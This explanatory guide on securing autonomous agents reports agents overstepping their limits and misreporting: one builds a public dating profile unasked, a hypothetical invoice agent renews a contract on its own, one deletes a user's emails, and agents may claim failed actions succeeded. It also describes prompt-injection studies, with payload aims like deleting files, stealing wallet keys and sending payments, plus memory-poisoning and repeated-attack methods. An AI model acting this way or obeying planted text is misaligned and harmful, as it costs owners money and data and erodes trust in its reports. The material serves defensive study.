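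Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, had a stranger version of the same problem when he set up his OpenClaw agent and told it to join Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". The agent also joined MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners. According to the AFP report in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), it wrote Luo a profile and began screening potential dates, which he had not expected. The profile described him as someone who would take you on "a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

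The agent's guess was plausible, since Luo was looking for love and "other platforms" literally covers a dating site. But he said the profile didn't show who he really was, and by then it was public. A model that fills in vague instructions with plausible guesses will sometimes do things the user would have refused.

In the same article, AFP reported a case that is easy to confuse with Luo's. A popular MoltMatch profile used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model, without her consent. Chong had no agent. A digital innovation professor told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her photos. If so, someone used an agent to carry out ordinary impersonation.

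### How likely a claim has to be

Agents can't wait for certainty and usually don't need it. How much evidence an agent needs before acting on a claim depends on what the user gains if the claim is true and loses if it is false.

Suppose a user has paid £2,020 for a holiday flat, and her agent finds the same flat on the same dates for £2,000. According to a web page, customers can cancel the first booking for a full refund. If that is true, cancelling and rebooking saves her £20. If it is false, doing so leaves her £2,000 worse off, because she pays for the flat twice.

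Call the gain B, the loss L, and the probability that the claim is true p. If the agent acts, it gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected value of acting is

pB − (1 − p)L

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent should act only if this is above zero, which means

p > L / (B + L)

For the flat, the threshold is 2,000 / 2,020, or just over 99%. Even an agent that is 95% sure should leave the booking alone, because changing it has an expected loss of £81 (0.95 × £20 − 0.05 × £2,000 = −£81). If the possible loss were also £20, any probability above 50% would justify acting.

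The agent can also check before it acts. Suppose a check costs £1 in time and fees and always gives the right answer. The agent then cancels only when the refund is real, and the expected value is pB − 1, which is £18 when p is 95%.

| Probability that the claim is true | Act at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −£990 | +£9 |
| 95% | −£81 | +£18 |
| 99% | −£0.20 | +£18.80 |
| 99.9% | +£17.98 | +£18.98 |
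| 99.99% | +£19.80 | +£19.00 |

Checking remains the better choice until the expected loss from a false claim, (1 − p)L, falls below the cost of the check. Here that happens when p, the probability that the claim is true, passes 99.95%, well above the point where acting without checking breaks even.

Real checks miss some false claims. If the check catches nine in ten, its value at 95% drops from £18 to £8. If it catches only eight in ten, its value is −£2, and the user would do better to keep her booking. The formula also gives every pound the same weight, so someone who can't afford to lose £2,000 should require more certainty than the formula gives as the threshold.

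### Why the model can't supply the probability

The easy way to get p is to ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates that number from the same context as its answer. If a false page has produced a wrong answer, it will tend to raise the stated confidence too. This would explain why confidence stayed high in the synthetic web while accuracy collapsed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured agents' overconfidence on 100 programming tasks. After one agent wrote a solution, a second agent running the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

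| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's estimates of the chance of success before any work began averaged 99%. Those estimates would roughly meet the threshold in the rule for the flat, even though about four in five attempts failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped. For Claude, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success (the calibration error) fell from 0.37 to 0.24, though the review cost about twice as much. For GPT, the new wording lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by nearly the same amount, so it didn't make them better at telling the two apart. A statistical correction of the original estimates almost eliminated GPT's calibration error, but it couldn't improve this ability much either. An agent needs to tell good solutions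 from bad ones to decide whether to act on a particular claim.

Researchers disagree about how useful raw confidence scores are. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that confidence consistently exceeds success, but considers the scores useful for ranking cases by how doubtful they are. In the ordinary reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one only 51% to 58% of the time (chance would be 50%). The tasks differ, so ranking may work only in some settings. An operator who wants to use the scores to prioritize checks should test them on the agent's own work.

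Training may eventually help agents recognize when they are likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In two text-based environments, this made small models' confidence a usable early warning of failure without hurting their success. The models mostly learned to predict which tasks they would fail, rather than which attempts at a given task would fail. Results were inconclusive in a simulated web shop, the test closest to an agent that spends money, because the agents succeeded too rarely.

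Most of this evidence is about whether an agent will complete a task, not whether a claim on a web page is true. The synthetic web test did cover claims, and the numbers there were no more trustworthy.

### How to check a claim

A useful check draws on evidence outside the model's own judgement and starts with an exact statement of what has to be true. For example, an agent can check "This booking qualifies for a full refund if the user cancels today" against a booking record, but "The flat has free cancellation" is too loose.

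The agent should then check the record that decides the question. For the flat, that is the set of terms attached to the booking in the user's account, since a general help page only describes what usually applies and a travel forum describes other people's bookings. At Amazon, the system's current configuration or the team that ran it would have been a better authority than a wiki about it. The system that receives a request sometimes compares it with its own records and rejects it if they conflict, but the agent shouldn't count on that. The booking site, for example, will process a cancellation even if it carries no refund.

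The agent should then check when someone last confirmed the fact and whether anything has changed since. A recent edit to the page doesn't prove that anyone confirmed it. A refund policy from 2024 may be accurate for 2024 bookings but useless for a current one. If a page has no date, the agent should check its claims about prices, rules or software versions before relying on them.

If no authoritative record is available, the agent has to compare sources, and it matters whether they are independent. The 99% threshold for the flat means that the odds in favour of the refund must exceed 100 to 1. Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1, and each source is nine times as likely to report a refund when one exists as when it doesn't. One source raises the odds to 36 to 1, which isn't enough. A second, independent source raises them to 324 to 1, and the agent can act. But if the second site copied the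 first, the odds stay at 36 to 1, no matter how many other sites did the same.

Agents are easily swayed by apparent agreement, as the comments in Zhang and colleagues' Moltbook test showed. To guard against this, the agent can trace each source's citations back to where the claim first appeared and check whether the sources share wording, figures or mistakes. Two pages that rest on the same study, one that no one else seems to mention, count as one source at most.

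Asking a second model does not provide independent confirmation. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict the outcome of tasks before work began, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

People seem to do this kind of checking fairly well, since participants in the synthetic web test were still 93% accurate when the false article was at the top of their results. Shah and Ozgur suggest that software could force agents to follow such a procedure, but they didn't test it. Until someone does, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent will follow these steps just because they are in its instructions, or that it has checked when it says it has.

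The procedure also works for permissions. "My user wants a dating profile" is an uncertain claim, and the user is the authoritative source. Luo's agent already had a chat channel to him, so it could have checked with one message.

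## Estimating how often an agent will be misled

How often attackers mislead an agent depends on three quantities. Let n be the number of pieces of untrusted content that the agent reads in a month, m the share of them that contain an attack, and s the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The expected number of successful attacks in a month is

n × m × s

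The number of items an agent reads, the share that contain planted instructions, and the share of those instructions that work all vary between channels, so the owner should multiply the three for each channel and add up the results. Suppose an agent reads 3,000 web pages a month, 8 pages in a million contain planted instructions, and 1% of those instructions work. The owner can expect 0.00024 successful attacks a month, or one in about 350 years. Suppose the agent also belongs to a group chat, where a stranger posts one malicious message a month and such messages always work. That adds one successful attack a month, so the group chat accounts for nearly all of the total. The 3,000 pages and the one message a month are invented, but the share of pages with planted instructions and the two success rates are close to published measurements.

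The owner can get n from the agent's logs, and it may be larger than she expects. An agent that reads ten new items at each of OpenClaw's half-hourly checks reads 14,400 a month, even if no one gives it a task. The owner has to start from other people's measurements for m and s.

### How much of the web contains planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches and rejected more than half. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites), since one operator can put the same instruction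 on thousands of pages.

Two services that index internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Some instructions have more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than this total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Get it to reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
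| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job applicant | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

Most of these came from the sites' own operators, and the main targets were programs that collect text in bulk. The first row includes 157 attempts to get the system to run a command, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts to obtain secrets appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one page in 8 million.

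Google found a similar mixture when it searched Common Crawl, and published its results on 23 April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people review the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, search-engine promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site's text was meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the user's files, though Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

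The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentage, and a rise over three months is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten planted instructions that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites. One set out a $5,000 PayPal payment step by step, one directed donations to a payment link, and one was written to delete what looks like a backup folder. Others were less alarming, such as a request for a poem about corn. Another requested a secret key but also told the model not to reveal "the flag", the term for the prize in hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

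Sewani takes the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Copying seems a simpler explanation, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions they collected, most of which are nuisances. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two April reports and concludes that neither team found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Ten examples can't give a value for m, because Sewani doesn't state how many pages Forcepoint searched.

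The activity Zscaler had found by July looks somewhat more organised. The operator of the fake Python library page had ten code repositories on GitHub, each linked to a similar site with planted instructions. According to Mascellino, the payment page also tried to cheat human developers. A separate site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site. When Zscaler supplied the genuine DeBank site for comparison, none of its 26 test models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

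An agent doesn't read pages at random, so none of these studies gives the value of m for a particular agent. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher ones beyond the 100,000th, which favours an agent that sticks to well-known sites. Attackers can offset this by pushing their pages up the search results, as they did in both of Zscaler's cases. A site can also show its planted text only to AI agents, so the archive saves a clean page. Phrase searches miss unusual wording, most other languages, and data injection, which needs no instructions.

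Common Crawl also does not cover email, private chat or most social media, where an attacker can pick a particular agent and write to it. Irarrázaval's assistant received over 6,000 hostile emails, a rate of attack that the 8-in-a-million figure would not have predicted.

### How often planted text works

Most of the instructions already planted on the web are weak. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial ones in 0.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when they left the HTML code in, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden. Part of that gap arose because a fifth of the HTML runs failed with errors, mostly because the page was too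 long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (May 2026) tested a working OpenClaw installation that, unlike a summariser, could send money. They ran version 2026.3.24 on a rented server and connected it to a browser, to real test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and to a wallet with a small amount of the cryptocurrency Solana. They also filled a folder with an invented user's files, including a valid wallet key.

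Each attack combined a channel, a technique and a goal. The five goals were to find wallet files and email them out, turn off the firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency. The techniques included adding the instruction to the end of an ordinary checklist and inventing a record of approvals. Seven channels, twelve techniques and five goals make 420 combinations, but only 169 were feasible:

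- Email, a local document and a public page on GitHub's text-sharing service Gist each had 50 cases, from ten techniques and five goals.
- The three chat services had 15 cases between them, one plain message for each goal on each service.
- Code repositories had four cases. Here the harmful code ran when the agent installed or loaded the package, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the model to take the final step.

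An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 judged this from the full record of each run. When the goal had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked for that effect, for example in the outgoing mail, the transaction records or the firewall's status. The table gives success rates without any added defence.

| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
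|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public page on Gist (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Attacks through group chat succeeded every time on every model, which suggests a cause outside the models. Zhao and colleagues found one in OpenClaw's code. The software labels emails and web pages as tool results when it adds them to the context, but it gave group messages the same label as the owner's requests, so the model had no marker to distinguish a stranger from the owner. Under the default settings, anyone in the group could address the agent, even from an account the owner had never approved for private messages. This version of OpenClaw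 predates 2.0, so an owner should test how the current one treats group messages before letting an agent into a group.

The public page was the least effective channel, with no successes on four models and a 20% success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results for local documents varied widely, possibly because the user told the agent to complete the items in a to-do list in order, and the planted instruction was in that list. Claude Opus 4.6 never carried it out, while GLM-5 did so half the time.

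### Totals depend on the mix of cases

The 10.7% total for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from 18 successful attacks in 169 cases. Fifteen of them were in group chat and two were in code repositories. Only one attack succeeded in the other 150 cases (0.7%), which used email, documents and the public page. An agent that uses only those channels therefore faces a much lower risk than 10.7%, and an agent in an open group chat faces a much higher one.

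The total would also change if Zhao and colleagues had chosen different numbers of cases. If all five rows of the table counted equally, Claude Opus 4.6 would score 30.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.4%, with no change in either model's behavior. The models' ranking also depends on the channel. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, but worse on email.

An owner should weight each channel by the number of attacks she expects there (n × m). If she expects nine attacks by email for every one in group chat, the overall rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%. Ten percentage points of that come from the group chat, so leaving the group would help her more than changing the model.

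### What a small test can rule out

When none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate may still be well above zero. If the rate is s and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in k trials is

(1 − s)^k

With s at 5.8% and k at 50, this comes to 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a result of 0 in 50 is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of trials closely approximates this upper limit on the true rate.

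| Trials without a success | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

High rates from small tests are just as uncertain. Four successes in four repository attacks are compatible with a true rate as low as 47%, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating that row as a precise estimate.

The 50 cases for each channel weren't fully independent either, because they used ten techniques five times each. If a technique that fails for one goal tends to fail for the others, the 50 cases provide less information than 50 independent ones. At the extreme, if the technique alone decides the outcome, they count as only ten trials, and the limit rises from 5.8% to 26%.

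### Results for newer models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no prompt injections succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The result is also specific to Anthropic's own browser software. An OpenClaw agent runs the same model in different software, and in LivePI's group chat tests, the software's labels probably mattered more than the choice of model.

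In OpenAI's tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often when the instructions were in content that an agent processed than when they came directly through the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which were generated by an automated attacker that OpenAI built. For attacks in processed content, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol and, for two other versions, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank their models against each other.

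Developers have used the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan to compare models. According to Zhao and colleagues, it came from a public competition with 1.8 million submissions and covers leaks of confidential data, prohibited content and unauthorised financial transactions. Most of the attacks remain private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

Even so, the benchmark quickly became outdated. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Claude models were close to its limit by the time Anthropic tested Opus 5. By then, Anthropic had developed a replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The new benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. The rates for the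 earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%.

### Attackers who try again

The chance that at least one of k independent attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 35 independent attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attempts are emails, sending all 35 costs almost nothing. The owner of an agent that resists 98% of attacks could therefore have about an even chance of suffering a loss within an afternoon.

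Real attempts are not fully independent, and published results show how far the formula's estimates are from measured rates. In an older Gray Swan test that The Decoder describes, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The last column of the table gives the formula's estimates based on the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
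| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates each time, by far the most after 100 attempts, probably because the average mixes easy and hard targets. The easy ones are misled within a few attempts and the hard ones resist nearly all of them, so further attempts add fewer and fewer successes. This offers an owner little reassurance unless she knows whether her agent is an easy or a hard target.

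Other kinds of dependence add to the risk. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the next attempt, so the success rate rises over repeated attempts. Agents that share a model and software also share weaknesses. If a company runs 500 identical agents, a page that misleads one of them will probably mislead most of those that read it, so the company can't treat them as 500 separate small risks. A single successful attack can also keep doing harm if it changes the agent's memory.

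Tests with fixed attack texts don't account for an attacker's ability to learn. Zhao and colleagues chose ten prompt templates from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, used the same ten on every model, and did not rewrite any that failed. A real attacker would revise them, as OpenAI's attacking model did with its emails against a simulated agent. Known texts also become less effective as developers train new models to resist them, so a falling score may be partly due to the test's age.

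*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new attacks, along with the files and websites needed to run them. Its 330 attacks succeeded considerably more often than those in three existing benchmarks. They were tested on seven agent programs and four frontier models, and succeeded more than 50% of the time against most combinations. The other combinations had lower rates, but with a significant loss of usefulness.

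That figure may be too high to use as s. The researchers ran the generated attacks on OpenClaw and filtered them, in part for effectiveness, so their set probably contains more working attacks than an ordinary attacker would produce. Some cases also begin with the harmful instruction already in the agent's memory or settings, which leaves out the step where many attacks would fail. An owner can take the 50% as evidence that strong attacks on current agents are easy to generate, but not as an estimate of how many of a stranger's emails will work.

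### How to test one's own agent

To measure s for her own agent, an owner needs a copy with the same model, software version, settings and skills, connected to test accounts and invented data. Zhao and colleagues re-created their invented user's files before every run so that changes from one run couldn't affect the next.

Testers should send test texts by a route an outsider would use, such as an email from an unknown address or a message from a new member of a group. If the tester pastes the text into the owner's chat, the software labels it as the owner's request, so the test no longer measures what happens to a stranger's message.

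The target should be harmless but resemble the real danger. A model that readily writes a test word to a file might still refuse to send money, so the file test would reveal little about payments. LivePI used a real transfer of 0.0001 SOL, a tiny amount, from the test wallet. For data theft, the tester can plant an invented password and see whether it reaches a mailbox she controls.

An evaluator should decide what counts as success before the first run, or she will be tempted to reclassify awkward results. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney registered the criteria before testing an unprotected email summariser, and ran harmless emails as well as injected ones. The harmless emails provide a baseline by showing whether the agent sometimes forwards private mail without any planted text.

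The agent's account of what it did is poor evidence, since it may report a failed action as done or omit one that succeeded. The tester should check the sent mail, the transaction record, the system settings and the files on disk. She should also record attempts that failed for an unrelated reason, such as an expired login, because the same attempt may succeed later.

An attack on an agent's memory works only if the agent stores the planted text and later acts on it, so the two steps should be measured separately. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) compared an OpenClaw agent's files before and after the first stage of the attack to see whether the agent had stored the text. For attacks where storage was uncertain, it then inserted the text into the files directly and measured how often the agent acted on it. If an agent stores the text in 20% of runs and later acts on it in 80% of those runs,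 the whole attack succeeds 16% of the time, but a test that starts with the text already stored would give 80%.

Each text needs several runs because a model can respond differently to the same context. But 300 runs of one text only show how the model responds to that text. Thirty different texts with ten runs each give a better idea of what an attacker could find, even though the 1% limit for 300 independent trials no longer strictly applies. Some texts should contain forged facts rather than instructions, and some should be out of date. Cost is not a major obstacle, since Li and colleagues generated working attacks for less than ten cents each and have released their code.

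A result holds only for the setup that produced it, so a new model, software version, channel or skill requires a new test. The owner can act on some failures without knowing their precise rate. If the agent sends money to a stranger because its software presents a group message as the owner's request, repeating the test will only lead to more transfers. The owner should take the agent out of the group until someone fixes the software.

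## Deciding which powers to give the agent

Estimates of how often attacks succeed are uncertain, but a successful attack can use only the powers the agent has. If an agent can't make payments, its owner doesn't need to know how often a web page could get it to pay. The owner can therefore choose the agent's powers before having reliable estimates of how often it fails.

Suppose the owner of a joinery workshop with eight employees wants an OpenClaw agent to do the firm's purchasing. It would track the stock of screws, glue and timber, compare prices, deal with suppliers' emails, place orders and pay invoices. She has to decide how much of this the agent should do alone.

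### Sources, actions and the paths between them

She begins by listing everything that can enter the agent's context and who can write to it. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the people who could reach such an agent, including anyone who messages it or posts in a channel it follows, anyone who writes a page, document or email it retrieves, the developers of its skills, anyone who impersonates a connected device, and the other users of a shared installation. They based the list on OpenClaw's design, not on tests, so it helps her avoid omissions but doesn't show which routes attackers favour. They also point out that stored sessions carry earlier content into later work, so the agent's memory belongs on her list too.

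| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| The owner's chat messages | The owner |
| The purchasing inbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Search results and suppliers' websites | Suppliers, and anyone whose page ranks high enough |
| The stock spreadsheet | All eight employees |
| Installed skills | Their developers, including through later updates |
| The agent's own memory | The agent, and through it everyone above |

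Next she should list the actions the agent can take rather than its tools, because a single email tool can search, send and delete. For each action, she notes whether the firm could undo it, the largest loss it could cause, and who else it affects.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Largest loss | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email or an order | Yes | A little time | Nobody |
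| Edit the stock spreadsheet | Yes, from a saved version | A day's confusion | Employees |
| Fetch a web page | No, if the address contains private data | Confidential prices and customer details | Customers |
| Send an email | No | The same, plus a promise the firm has to keep | Suppliers and customers |
| Place an order | Often, until dispatch | £10,000, the firm's credit with suppliers | The supplier |
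| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | £15,000 of invoices due | The supplier, who gets no money |
| Make a bank transfer | Rarely | £40,000, the balance of the account | Employees waiting for wages |

The typical transfer might be £300, but she should enter the amount an attacker could take if he controlled the tool, as David C recommends. She should also consider what the agent could do by combining its powers. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise*, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. An agent that can both change a supplier's bank details and pay invoices can send £15,000 to a stranger in two ordinary-looking steps. If it can only change the details, whoever makes the payment still has a chance to notice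 the change.

The model chooses every action based on one context that holds all the text the agent reads, so by default each source has a path to each action. The workshop has five untrusted sources (everything except the owner's messages) and five consequential actions (everything except drafting and editing the spreadsheet), which makes 25 paths. The owner doesn't have to think of an attack for each path, but she marks them all and looks for a boundary on each that would limit the harm even if the model were fooled. A sentence in the agent's rules doesn't count as such a boundary, and OpenAI's guide calls instructions alone a weak defence.

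### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination of powers: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can get an agent with all three to collect the private data and send it to him.

Besides email, outward communication includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the agent shows its user, if the user clicks on it. A single tool can give an agent all three properties. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read bug reports from strangers, access private code and publish proposed changes.

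He lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found attacks of this kind, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Vendors can't do that for people who combine tools themselves, as OpenClaw owners do. He advises these users to avoid the combination entirely. He puts little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

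Access to the workshop's inbox would give its agent all three parts of the trifecta, because strangers can write to the inbox, it contains confidential prices, and the agent can reply. But the trifecta covers only the theft of data. It doesn't cover the hidden paragraph that got the café owner's agent to pay three dollars, because that attacker wanted money and didn't need her data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

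Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, widens the trifecta to cover such cases. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it alters something outside the conversation, such as a file, a security setting or a bank balance. A session ends when the agent starts again with a fresh context.

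Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, looks things up in old mail and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three designs that would prevent this. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so that the spam never enters its context. It could run without any real data, for instance in a test environment. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

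A bot needs real data to manage an inbox, so in practice the choice is between restricting senders and restricting recipients. A list of trusted senders lets some attacks in, because friends forward messages from strangers and attackers take over friends' accounts. A list of trusted recipients seems better for most people, because the bot can read everything but a successful attack can't make it send data to a new address. An attack could still put something false in a summary, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes that the rule doesn't prevent.

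If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta doesn't allow the agent to act autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds its user's private details. It asks her to confirm every reservation or deposit, and it opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources. It never opens addresses it has composed itself, because it could hide her details in them. An OpenClaw agent with access to a browser, its owner's email and the command line also has all three properties, so under the rule it shouldn't run its half-hourly checks with those powers without supervision.

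The Rule of Two covers damage as well as the theft that the trifecta addresses. An attack that changes state, such as switching off a firewall or deleting a folder, can do harm without stealing data or sending a message outside. Willison's advice is stricter about theft, since he makes no exception for supervised agents and doesn't limit his warning to a single session.

Applying the limit to each session separately can miss an attack on an agent with a memory. Suppose a web page gets the agent to save a false instruction on Monday, in a session without private data. On Tuesday the agent opens the inbox with that instruction in its context. Both sessions comply if judged only by their tools, but the attacker's text is now in a session with access to private data. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security commentator asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state,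 which Meta's definition leaves open. HiddenLayer's demonstration, in which a page altered OpenClaw's scheduled tasks, is a good reason to include it. The owner should treat memory as untrusted input whenever an earlier session could have copied outside text into it.

Both rules work against data injection as well as planted instructions, since neither depends on recognising the attack. As Meta acknowledges, they don't protect against mistakes that involve no attacker, such as when Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails.

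### Power to change things without private data

The hardest case for the Rule of Two is an agent that reads the open web and can change things but has no private data, because it appears to have only two of the three properties. Meta's example is a research assistant that uses a browser without saved logins to fill in forms and send requests to any website.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers changes an agent makes as well as data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which showed three overlapping circles and labelled every overlap of two as safe (Conffab, *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). He argued that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without access to sensitive data. He also recognised that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

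Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the diagram's overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk", but kept the rule.

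Ayzenberg's answer covers harm to the user, but it makes the rule harder to apply. The user's bank account now counts as a sensitive system even if the agent can't see the balance, and so does a firewall that holds no secrets. An agent that reads untrusted content and can seriously damage one of the user's systems has all three properties by definition. Because checking for access to private data can miss this, the user has to go through the agent's possible actions and the largest loss each could cause, as the workshop's owner did.

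His answer also doesn't cover harm to other people. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation didn't compromise its own user's security, and a research assistant with no logins could still send a thousand fake enquiries to small businesses. Meta lists spam among the risks that the rule doesn't address, so the owner needs the column for who else an action affects. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while there is no dependable defence against prompt injection, and it works well as a minimum standard.

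### A valid credential and an authorised action

An agent can also misuse access it's supposed to have. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, and the payment system accepts the agent's credential. But nobody gave the agent the task of renewing the subscription, which commits the company to a contract.

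A credential, such as a password or digital key, gets the agent into a system, but whether an action is authorised depends on whom the agent is acting for and what they asked it to do. OpenAI compares the agent with the employee or conventional software it might replace. Faced with a renewal, an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because renewing falls outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewing helps with its task.

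A spending cap and a list of approved suppliers would both let this renewal through. The company needs a check tied to the task, for example a payment system that pays only invoices that match an existing purchase order. A renewal has no such order, so the system would send it to a person, however sensible the agent's reasons were. Jack Luo's agent also had access but not permission when it used a legitimate web connection to write him a dating profile.

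### Ways to remove a path

Read-only access is enough for any task that ends in advice. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The agent can propose changes but can't put them into use, and the repository's policies block the unsafe ones. The agent may still waste the developer's time. An owner should check what "read-only" covers, because fetching a page can leak data. The owner should also check again after updates. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may later gain write access, and recommends keeping new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

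An agent can read untrusted sources in one session and take consequential actions in another, so that the two don't share a context. This works only if the text passed between the sessions is harmless. If the session that read the web writes a summary for the session that sends emails, the summary may include a sentence that an attacker planted on a web page.

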